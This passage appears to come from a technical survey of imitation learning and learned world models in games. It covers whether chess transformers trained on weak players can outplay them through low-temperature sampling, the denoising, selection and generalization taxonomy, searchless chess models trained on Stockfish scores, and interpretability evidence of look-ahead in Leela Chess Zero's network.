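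In Manhattan, a legal turn from a given intersection always leads to the same next intersection, so every transition probability P is 0 or 1 and the bound on the error is zero. An agent that met the theorem's conditions there would contain an exact street map. The taxi models don't meet them, because the only kind of goal they accept is to end the ride at a given destination. Such a goal has a depth of one, where the theorem gives no useful bound. The exemption for immediate goals doesn't apply either, since the destination may be dozens of moves away.

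A model can be good at this task with an incomplete map. In the eight-intersection town, a taxi could reach every destination without using the street between 2 and 6. Only goals that depend on this street, such as driving straight from 2 to 6 before going on to 8, would guarantee that an agent knows it. The shortest-path models never had such goals, so their high success rate doesn't imply that they know the streets off their usual routes.

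The random-walk model fits the theorem's general message better, since it handles more situations and has the better map. But the theorem doesn't imply that an agent that fails has no map. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could know its environment well and still miss its goals because of planning errors. The taxi that loses its place is a similar case.

Most behavior-cloned policies are even further from meeting the theorem's conditions. Othello-GPT has no input for a goal, so nobody can offer it the bets that the proof requires. A cloned policy that does accept goals learns to match the players' choices, so its performance on goals they never pursued isn't guaranteed. Othello and chess also violate the condition that every state be reachable from every other, because Othello discs never leave the board and pawns never move backward. Counting a new game as a return to the start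 would get around this, but the policy would then have to pursue goals that span many games.

The theorem's conditions may be stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless, but the researchers could still extract a model with a low average error. The error shrank with goal depth n in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. However, the agents had learned from random actions, so their training data resembled the random walks through Manhattan more than the shortest paths.

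## Amateur chess games: a model that outplays the people it copied

A model can know the rules of a game and still play it badly, because behavior cloning rewards it for reproducing its demonstrators' mistakes. But a model can also outperform the people it copies. The 1992 autopilot that flew more smoothly than its pilots was an early sign of this. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the idea in chess, where ratings put every player's skill on one scale. They trained three models only on games by players below a certain rating, and two outplayed everyone in their training data. The researchers call this transcendence.

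A similar effect had already appeared in Maia, a set of chess bots that imitate human players at particular levels. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* says that each bot plays above the level it was trained on, and compares the bot for 1100-rated players to a committee of such players. The weakest Maia bot learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but plays at about 1500, according to *Transcendence*, a blog post about the paper by Zhang and Malach (2024). This observation was the main inspiration for their experiment.

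### Three models of weak players

Zhang and colleagues drew on a Lichess database of about a billion games played between January and October 2023. They made three training sets, limited to players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500, and trained a transformer with 50 million parameters on each. The average Lichess rating is around 1500, so even the set with the highest limit leaves out the better half of players.

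The models, called ChessFormers, read games as text and predict the next character, as Karvonen's chess models do. The text contains the moves and the final result. The models never receive the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and nothing restricts their output to legal moves. A model that fails to produce a legal move in five tries loses the game.

To rate the models, the researchers first rated their opponents, three levels of Stockfish, by having them play several hundred games against Maia bots on Lichess. The three levels had ratings of about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level.

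The results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its most likely moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts a player would. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the below-1000 model's rating is given as about 1450 elsewhere in the paper. The model trained on players below 1500 did not outperform the players in its training data.

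Even the lower figure is a large improvement. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should take about 93% of the points against a player rated 1000.

### Why copying alone can't beat the best player

Zhang and colleagues define transcendence for an idealized case. Suppose that k players supply the data, and that player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). In every position, each player is equally likely to be the one whose move goes into the record. With unlimited data, a model that minimizes its prediction loss then learns the average of the players:

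f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

Let r(x,y) be the reward for playing move y in position x, such as the resulting chance of winning, and let R(f) be the average reward of a policy f over a set of test positions. The model transcends its data if its R is higher than that of every player in the data.

Sampling from f̄ can't achieve this. Picking a move from the average is the same as picking a player at random and letting that player move, so its expected reward is the average of the players' rewards:

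R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

If three players find the best move 50%, 40% and 30% of the time, the model finds it 40% of the time, less often than the best player. More data or a larger network won't help, because the model already predicts the players perfectly.

### Turning the average into a vote

Lowering the temperature changes how the model uses its predictions, with no further training. In the usual convention, which Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, also use, a temperature of τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

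p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

Suppose players find the best move 40% of the time and play each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability. The best move gets 0.4² = 0.16 and the others get 0.01 each, so the best move's share rises to 0.16/0.22, or about 73%. As the temperature approaches 0, its share approaches 100%.

Zhang and Malach compare this to an auditorium full of 1000-rated players who shout advice to a beginner. Each of them blunders now and then, but they rarely make the same blunder at the same time, so the beginner does well by following the loudest suggestion. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although a move can win with less than half the votes.

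The vote can favor a move that none of the players usually chooses. Suppose two players each choose the best move 40% of the time and a bad move 60% of the time, but their bad moves are different. Each player's most likely move is a mistake, so lowering the temperature on a model of either one alone would make it play worse. Averaging the two gives the best move 40% and each bad move 30%, so the best move is now the most likely.

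The paper proves that the vote works in two simple cases. In one, a single player normally makes the best move but sometimes moves at random. The player's most common move is then always the best one, so a model trained on their games can outplay them. Essentially the same thing happened with the autopilot.

The other case is a group of specialists, each of whom plays perfectly in some positions and randomly in the rest. If there are ten specialists and only one understands a position with 30 legal moves, the group plays the best move with probability 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13 and each other move with probability 0.03. A model that picks the most likely move would play perfectly in every position, even if each specialist does so in only a tenth of them.

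The paper's temperature formula, exp(p/τ) divided by the sum of such terms, uses the probabilities themselves, while the usual convention uses their logarithms. The difference is large at moderate temperatures. In the 40% example, the paper's formula gives the best move a probability of only 23% at a temperature of 0.5 and 18% at a temperature of 1, where sampling should leave the probabilities unchanged. In the paper's description of the experiments, a temperature of 1 gives the original distribution, so they presumably used the usual convention. The proofs hold either way, because both formulas select the most likely move as the temperature approaches 0.

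### When the players share a mistake

The vote fails when one mistake is more popular than the best move. Suppose that half the players grab a pawn and fall into a trap, 40% find the best move, and 10% play something else. Lowering the temperature now reduces the probability of the best move:

| Temperature | Best move, errors spread over six moves | Best move, half the players share a blunder |
|---|---|---|
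| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 51% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Players make the best move equally often in both cases, so the important difference is in which wrong moves they choose. Momentary lapses should lead players to different wrong moves, but a common misunderstanding, or a trap that works on nearly everyone at that level, should lead many of them to the same one.

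Shared errors have this effect among language models too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

Lowering the temperature of a single language model also helps only if the right answer is already among its favorites. Talwar and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with a temperature of 0.25:

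| Model | Competition mathematics | Graduate science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 39.0% → 63.1% | 28.6% → 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1% → 75.4% | 35.9% → 35.1% |

Lowering the temperature helped the base model a great deal in mathematics but barely helped on the science questions, where its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The Instruct version, which was further trained to follow instructions, gained little on either test.

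Zhang and colleagues also found that low temperatures helped language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. This result supports the idea that the most likely answer tends to be better than a random one, but it doesn't show transcendence, because they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

### A vote on letters

The theory also differs from the chess models in that it concerns a vote on whole moves. A ChessFormer writes its moves one character at a time, so the temperature applies to each character.

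Suppose 40% of players choose the pawn move d4, 30% choose the knight move Nf3 and 30% choose the knight move Nc3. The most popular move is d4, but the most popular first character is N, at 60%. A model that always picks the most likely character will therefore move a knight. At a temperature of 0.5, sharpening the character probabilities reduces the probability of d4 from 40% to 31%, while sharpening the probabilities of whole moves would raise it to 47%.

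*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that, for language models in general, sharpening each step differs from sharpening whole answers. Sharpening each step favors a first step that leads to many mediocre continuations over one that leads to a few very likely ones. Sharpening whole answers is normally impractical because there are too many possible answers to compare, but in chess a program could easily compute the probability of every legal move's full text and choose the highest. The ChessFormers improved even with sharpening applied letter by letter, so that can't have hurt them too much, but sharpening whole moves might work better.

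### Where the improvement comes from

To find out which moves improve, Zhang and colleagues had the model trained on players below 1000 play 100 games at near-zero temperature against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. For each of the model's moves, about 38 per game, they also drew 100 moves that it might have made at a temperature of 1. Stockfish then estimated the chance of winning after each one:

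| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is in Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain is only about two percentage points per move, but in some positions it is more than five. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned a black rook against the queen, and every reply except one rook move loses a lot of material. Lowering the temperature shifts the model's choice to that move. In a quiet position, several moves may be about equally good, so it hardly matters which one the model picks. One or two blunders often decide a weak player's game, so a small average gain per move can produce a large gain in rating.

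The table also shows that the real vote is far from the ideal one, since the model's favorite move is Stockfish's first choice in fewer than a third of positions. In the other positions, some of the model's favorites are probably nearly as good as Stockfish's, but many must be mistakes that weak players have in common.

### Why the third model didn't improve

Zhang and colleagues think the model trained on players rated below 1500 failed to outplay them because its data was less diverse. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who does the same.

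They tested this by measuring how much players' choices differ in the same position. Their measure, H, is the entropy of the players' moves divided by its largest possible value, which is log₂ n for n legal moves. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. They took a million games from each training set and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 2,700 to 3,200 per set. As predicted, average H was highest for players rated below 1000 and lowest for players rated below 1500.

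This is weak support for the explanation. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so the test mainly covers openings, while many decisive blunders come later. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the best move is the most common one, which the theory requires. In the example with the best move at 40% and six errors at 10% each, H is 0.90 if there are seven legal moves. If a blunder has 30%, the best move 20% and five other moves 10% each, H rises to 0.94, but the blunder now wins the vote. The theory also doesn't require many different players, since a single player with random lapses is enough.

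The results also fit the simpler explanation that a rating of about 1500 is the best a network of this size can do with this training. All three models ended up at roughly that level, whatever the limit on their training data. Karvonen's larger model is the same size, and Zhang and colleagues built on its code. It learned from much stronger players, but its score against Stockfish corresponds to a rating of only about 1450. The comparison is rough, since the two studies estimated their opponents' ratings differently. Training a larger network on the same games by players below 1500 would help to settle the question. If it reached 1700, lack of diversity could not have been the main obstacle.

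Stronger players still vary a good deal in their choices. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which set a record by predicting 57.1% of human moves on a standard test, using the players' ratings and the recent history of the board. (This Chessformer is unrelated to the ChessFormers in *Transcendence*.) In the other 43% of cases, the player chose a different move from the one the model rated most likely. Many of those moves were presumably just as good, so the figure doesn't directly measure how much a vote could improve play.

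### How far the result reaches

The ratings come only from games against engines. A model rated 1500 should score about 43% against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels, 12% against the middle one and 2% against the strongest, so most of the information comes from 100 games against one opponent. The 95% margin on that opponent's own rating is about 45 points, which is small compared with the 450-point lead. But a weakened engine doesn't make the same mistakes as a person, so a model that avoids simple blunders might do better or worse against people than its rating suggests. Games between the model and people rated 1000 would test the claim more directly.

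The idealized theory assumes that every player could have appeared in every position. In practice, a model soon reaches positions that nobody in its data played, so it has no recorded moves to count as votes and must predict what the players would have done by generalizing from similar positions. The theory also assumes that test positions resemble those in training. Chess models can perform much worse when the positions differ, as Balogh and Jelasity found when they started games with random moves.

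If a ChessFormer estimates the players' skill from their earlier moves, as Karvonen's model seems to, it also doesn't give every player equal weight in its predictions. When it avoids blunders, its game looks like one played by the better players in its data, and it may then imitate them more closely. This could help explain the improvement, but by itself it should not make the model better than the best of those players.

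The method has also worked best with weak players, who make more careless errors for it to remove. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note that imitation may fail to match the strength of human experts. In chess and Go, they combined a model trained by imitation with search, which examines possible continuations before choosing a move. The combination played better than imitation alone and predicted human moves more accurately.

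A model of human play doesn't have to run at the lowest temperature. In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, Hsueh and Ikeda compared three ways to choose moves from a model of human Go players, and found that a setting between ordinary sampling and always taking the top move was best at producing the intended playing strength. This makes sense if the aim is a realistic opponent, because scattered errors are part of how a 1000-rated player plays.

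A model that plays like a weak player may also contain knowledge that a vote on its moves would miss. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, which takes the players' ratings as an input, in positions where it blundered when set to imitate weak players but found the best move when set to imitate strong ones. Linear probes could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, with about 96% accuracy at every rating. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a move, making a separate version for each concept. This raised the model's share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% when it was imitating players below 1200.

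However, Maia-2 learned from players across a wide range of ratings, and the test used only positions it could already solve at its highest level. Its hidden knowledge may therefore come from the stronger players. It is still unknown whether a model trained only on players rated below 1000 contains much knowledge that doesn't show in its most likely moves.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

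Removing scattered errors is one way for a model to outperform its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill denoising and describe two others, skill selection and skill generalization. Each depends on a different kind of variety in the data:

| Way of outperforming the sources | Who knows the answer | What has to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Many sources, but unreliably | The errors they make |
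| Selection | Specialists in the subject | Who contributes on which subject |
| Generalization | No single source | The examples of how to combine knowledge |

To test them, the researchers built an imaginary world with about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. They took its structure from real data but invented the names, so a language model could not have learned the facts beforehand. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained models on these paragraphs, then asked the models to complete facts.

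In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts who were right only 20% of the time, the model got more than 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most likely answer. This is because, for each fact, about 20 experts agree on the truth, while the other 80 are divided among many falsehoods. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' accuracy, as the theory predicts.

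Selection works when people contribute more on the subjects they know best. The proof that sampling can't beat the best player doesn't apply in this case, because it assumes that everyone contributes equally in every situation. Suppose that one chess player finds the best move 90% of the time in open positions and 10% of the time in closed ones, while another does the reverse. If both kinds of position are equally common in the test, each player is right half the time. If each also supplies 90% of the recorded moves in the kind of position they play well, a model that samples from the record, without a low temperature or any way to tell which player made a move, will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

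For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that ordinary sampling can beat both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r is each expert's expected reward on question x, g is the share of the data on x that comes from each, and E is the average over test questions. In words, the better expert on a question must also tend to contribute more on it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one expert is right 90% of the time on everything, the other is right 80% of the time, and the better one writes 60% of the data, the condition holds but the model gets only 86%.

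In the selection experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas, and each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, and it did better the more strictly the experts kept to what they knew. But the experts' false beliefs were still random, so denoising may have contributed too. A stricter test would give the non-experts the same false belief, since shared misconceptions are why selection is needed.

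Real chess records probably contain some selection, because players choose their own openings. After the first few moves of an unusual opening, the data comes mostly from people who like to play it and may understand it better than other players.

Generalization is the hardest of the three. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. The model has to say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, which neither expert knows. The experts in this experiment made no errors, and the training data included up to 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert knew, to show the model how to combine facts.

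Guessing from the most common answers would get about 20% of the new combinations right. The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, got 34% with all 80,000 examples, although it recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%, while varying the wording of the two-step facts made no difference. Letting the model write down the intermediate step, here Galadron Abyss, raised accuracy to more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

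One explanation for generalization is that training favors simpler solutions. Memorizing two-step examples requires one entry per example, whereas learning to combine facts requires one entry per fact and a rule for joining them. Once there are more examples than facts, combining is simpler. But with 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, the model still failed on most new combinations. Its accuracy also rose steadily with the number of examples instead of jumping once combining became simpler. A preference for simplicity may push the model toward combining facts, but real training seems to follow it only partly.

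Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, in which a model would find something that doesn't come from its sources' knowledge at all. The chess experiments offer no evidence of it, and Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that removing errors doesn't show that a model can devise solutions beyond human experts. A model needs another source of information, such as an engine's evaluation of each position, to learn moves that its human demonstrators would never consider.

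## Chess positions scored by engines: look-ahead in a single pass

A chess engine scores a position by searching through possible moves and replies and comparing the positions they lead to. A network trained on these scores is given the result of the search but none of its steps. It gets much of its skill from the scores, but it has to learn its own way of computing them from the position.

### Human labels and search labels in Go

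The AlphaGo Zero experiment is an early example of how much the source of the labels matters. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained two networks of the same design. One learned to predict human experts' moves, while the other started from random play and learned from games against itself.

The self-play network also learned by predicting moves. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of a tree search, in which the network suggested moves to explore and estimated who was winning in the positions they led to. The share of simulations that went to each move became the label, π_search, and training minimized

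−Σₐ π_search(a|s) · log p(a|s)

where p is the network's own prediction. This is behavior cloning with a search as the demonstrator. The search usually picks better moves than the network alone, so the labels were always a step ahead of the network, and each improvement in the network made the next search stronger.

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program beat it within 24 hours of training. Both used tree search in play, so the result reflects the search as well as the networks. Still, it shows that accuracy at predicting experts' moves is a poor measure of strength, because a player better than the experts must sometimes choose different moves.

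The labels reflected much stronger play than the network could learn. A larger AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A chess program from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) has a similar gap, with a rating of 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move and 1,658 without search.

The two Go networks were trained on different positions and different labels. A later chess experiment used positions from human games and took only the labels from an engine.

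### Ten million games with new labels

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million Lichess games. They had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, with a twentieth of a second for each move, and ignored the moves people had played. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

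Each label is an estimated chance of winning. Stockfish measures an advantage c in hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted it with a standard formula:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·c))

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" trained transformers to predict an engine's estimate of the chance of winning, given a position and a move. The estimates were divided into 128 bins, and an advantage of one pawn comes to about a 59% chance. To play, the program scores every legal move and picks the best. This takes one pass per legal move, about 30 in a typical position, but the program never tries out the opponent's replies.

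| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move predictions only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish as used for the labels | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

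Memorization can't explain these results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. On Lichess, the largest model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people, but only 2299 when it played mostly against other programs.

The Lichess player used search, but only in positions it had already won. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate a score of 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so training did not favor the quicker one and the model could move aimlessly in a won position. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them. This probably turned some draws into wins.

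The models play far better than most of the people whose games supplied the positions. This differs from outplaying one's demonstrators by a majority vote over their moves, because the demonstrator here is Stockfish, and the largest model is still 412 Elo points below it. By the Elo formula, Stockfish should take about 91% of the points in a match between them.

### What limits the copy

Better labels did not close the gap in a small test. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish up to ten times as long per move and trained 9-million-parameter models on the resulting labels. Puzzle accuracy was 84.0% with the shortest time and 83.3% with the longest. At that size, what the network can compute seems to limit accuracy, rather than the quality of the labels.

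More data and larger models helped, up to a point. Models above about 7 million parameters began to memorize their training data when trained on only 10,000 games, but not when trained on larger datasets. It is unclear whether size still helps above 136 million parameters. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the same three models by their games against Stockfish at 2403, 2584 and 2505, with the middle-sized model highest.

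The kind of label also affected playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues trained one model to predict Stockfish's score for a move and another to predict only its best move, each on 40 million examples. The score-trained model was about 250 rating points stronger. A best-move label doesn't distinguish a second choice that is nearly as good from a move that loses the queen. Scores for all legal moves also cover the bad ones, which a record of expert choices leaves out.

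Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, since a network might carry out a search step by step through its layers. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. Depth matters up to a point, but it also helps with many tasks that involve no search, so finding out whether a network looks ahead requires examining its activations.

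### A knight sacrifice, seen from inside

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it learned from the search results of an earlier Leela model, so all its training examples came from engines. The researchers switched off the engine's search and studied only the network's choice of move.

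Unlike the transcript models, which have to infer the board, this network receives the position directly. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares and computes a move's probability from the squares where the move starts and ends. The researchers guessed that it might also store future moves in the activations for the squares those moves involve.

In one of the positions studied, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Counting each side's turn as one move, the rook move is the third.

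The researchers used activation patching to find where the network keeps the information behind its choice. They first changed the position slightly, on the square h6, so that the knight move was no longer good. They ran the network on this altered position and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the original position, but replaced one square's activations in one layer with the saved ones and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the knight move became much less likely, that square must have held information the network needed at that layer. They repeated this for every square and layer.

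In the early layers, the important square was h6, the only square where the two positions differed. In the middle layers it was h4, which the rook doesn't reach until the third move. In the last layers it was g6, where the knight lands.

The same pattern held on average over about 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, swapping the activations on the third move's square reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Swapping those on the most influential other square in each puzzle (excluding the changed square and the first move's square) reduced the log-odds by an average of 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

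They also found part of the route the information takes. An attention head is a component that copies information between squares. In one head in layer 12, a single number, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, controls how much the first move's square receives from the third move's square. Setting this number to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the same head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

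Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers blocked information from the third move's square in the heads for the piece that would land there. This reduced the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, which suggests the network uses these heads to compute what the piece would do from its new square.

Given the square of the first move, a probe trained on the network's activations after layer 12 found the third move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network. The patching results matter more because they show that the network's choice depends on this information.

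### How the positions were chosen

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about one in forty. They kept a puzzle only if the Leela network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50% and a much weaker network gave each of them no more than 10%. The weaker network also had to assign a high probability to the opponent's reply, so that the continuation was nearly forced.

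This is a sensible way to find look-ahead if it exists, but it doesn't measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The forced replies also help explain the probe's high accuracy, since there was usually only one continuation to predict.

Sacrifices are also overrepresented in the selected puzzles. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6, compared with 47% before selection. All the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. There, the special link in layer 12 mattered less than the rest of its head, so the link may be mainly a mechanism for sacrifices.

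The researchers also selected the altered positions, keeping only those where the network largely stopped favoring the original move. Patching required this selection, but as a result the experiment can't measure how reliably the network detects that a combination no longer works.

### How far ahead, and along how many lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer puzzles. Swapping activations on the fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, though still higher than on an untrained network, so the seventh move is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

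The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the next move went to a different square. It responded to this pattern whether it came at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. The network therefore seems to have a mechanism it can reuse at different points in a line, but only for lines with a certain pattern. A different head mattered more when the line didn't end in checkmate.

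Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line at a time. Cruz selected 609 positions in which the network split its probability about equally between two good moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This shows that each line's continuation supports its own first move. The result is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines, because when two moves share nearly all the probability, lowering the probability of one generally raises that of the other.

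*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports look-ahead in one example from a newer Leela network. The researchers also broke the network's activations down into simpler features and identified the 100 that most affected each of the top two moves. On average, only 7% of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. The network seems to work on its candidate moves largely in parallel, as one might expect, since it computes each move's probability from that move's own squares.

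### Finding the move and not playing it

The network can also rank the winning move first at a middle or late layer and then output a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in many puzzles when they studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. To see which move the network would output after each layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers.

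They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated the look-ahead experiments on them. The third move's square still mattered, and a probe identified the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Yet the network usually replaced a sacrifice or an attack with a quiet move.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding the solution. They tested this by shifting the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously missed, but also to miss 129 it had previously solved.

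The preference for safety makes sense in most games. The network has a rating of 2268 when its moves come from the final layer, but only 1670 when they come from the layer before. The final layer makes the network much stronger overall, although it discards some correct sacrifices.

Incorrect training labels don't seem to have caused these errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its simulations on the correct move. The network would have had the right label if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. It had learned a way of choosing moves that suited the positions in its training data but was wrong for these puzzles.

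*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) proposes a different remedy. It further trains a network of the kind Monroe and colleagues describe, using the results of games the network plays without search. Leela's networks learn to imitate a search, but a network that plays without search has to commit to a single move, so an override is more likely to lose it the game. The paper conjectures that this training moves the overridden solutions back to first place.

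### Planning or stored patterns

A player who plans, in the ordinary sense, uses the rules to work out the consequences of possible moves and chooses by comparing them. A player who relies on patterns connects features of the current position, such as a trapped king and an open path for a rook, directly with a good move. Cruz says the experiments can't settle which of these the network does.

The importance of h4 fits both accounts to some degree. The rook gives checkmate from that square, so a detector for this type of checkmate might well store information there. The piece-movement heads and the mechanism that works at several points in a line are harder to explain as memorized positions, and suggest that the network combines smaller steps.

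However, a reliable planner should never miss a checkmate in one move. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The newer Leela network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and gave another move, a pawn capture, 35.8%. When the researchers removed a white pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 91.7%. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, too, the network estimated higher winning chances after the correct move than after the move it chose. Comparing the positions after the two moves would have corrected nearly all of these mistakes, so the network can't be doing this dependably in its single pass.

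The network has most likely learned a limited form of look-ahead for familiar kinds of tactics, and this competes with general rules of thumb for good play.

Unfamiliar positions are another test, because stored patterns should help less there. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter model to predict Stockfish's best moves. They removed from its training data all positions with sets of pieces that require a pawn promotion, such as three white queens. The model still solved 54.7% of puzzles with such sets, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. Even on artificial boards with up to 15 knights, 90% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

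Whole games were harder for the model, which played in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, numbered from 0 (the weakest) to 4. In standard chess, it finished between levels 2 and 3. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, it fell to between levels 0 and 1. A lack of memorized openings doesn't fully explain the drop, because full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. Against opponents on Lichess, the model's ratings in the two forms of chess were almost the same, perhaps because people also rely on familiar patterns.

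The model's command of the rules and short tactics thus transferred to new positions better than its general strength did. Mészáros and colleagues didn't examine its activations, so their results don't show whether look-ahead was responsible. Repeating the Leela patching experiments on Chess960 positions would test this more directly.

Researchers could help separate planning from pattern matching by building pairs of positions that look alike, except that in one of them a distant piece refutes the combination at the third, fifth or seventh move. Unlike with the altered positions used for patching, they would have to choose these pairs without regard to how the network responds. A network that plans should abandon the first move whenever the refutation falls within the number of moves it can look ahead, even if the arrangement of pieces is new to it.

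Researchers could also edit the network's representation of the third move to encode a different move, as others have edited the board inside Othello models. If the network then chose the first move that prepares the new continuation, this would be strong evidence that it chooses moves by looking at where they lead. So far, swapping activations has mainly shown that the network plays worse without information about the future, not that it can use new information to form a different plan.

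## Minecraft and internet gameplay videos: learning when the button presses are missing

A record of a chess game lists every move, but most recorded play is video, which shows what happened on the screen but not what the player pressed. Behavior cloning can't use such video directly because there are no actions to copy. Some researchers infer the missing keys from what happens next. Others train models that learn the game's dynamics mostly from the images and need logged keys for only about 100 hours of play. Researchers can also collect the unusual videos in which players display their controller on the screen.

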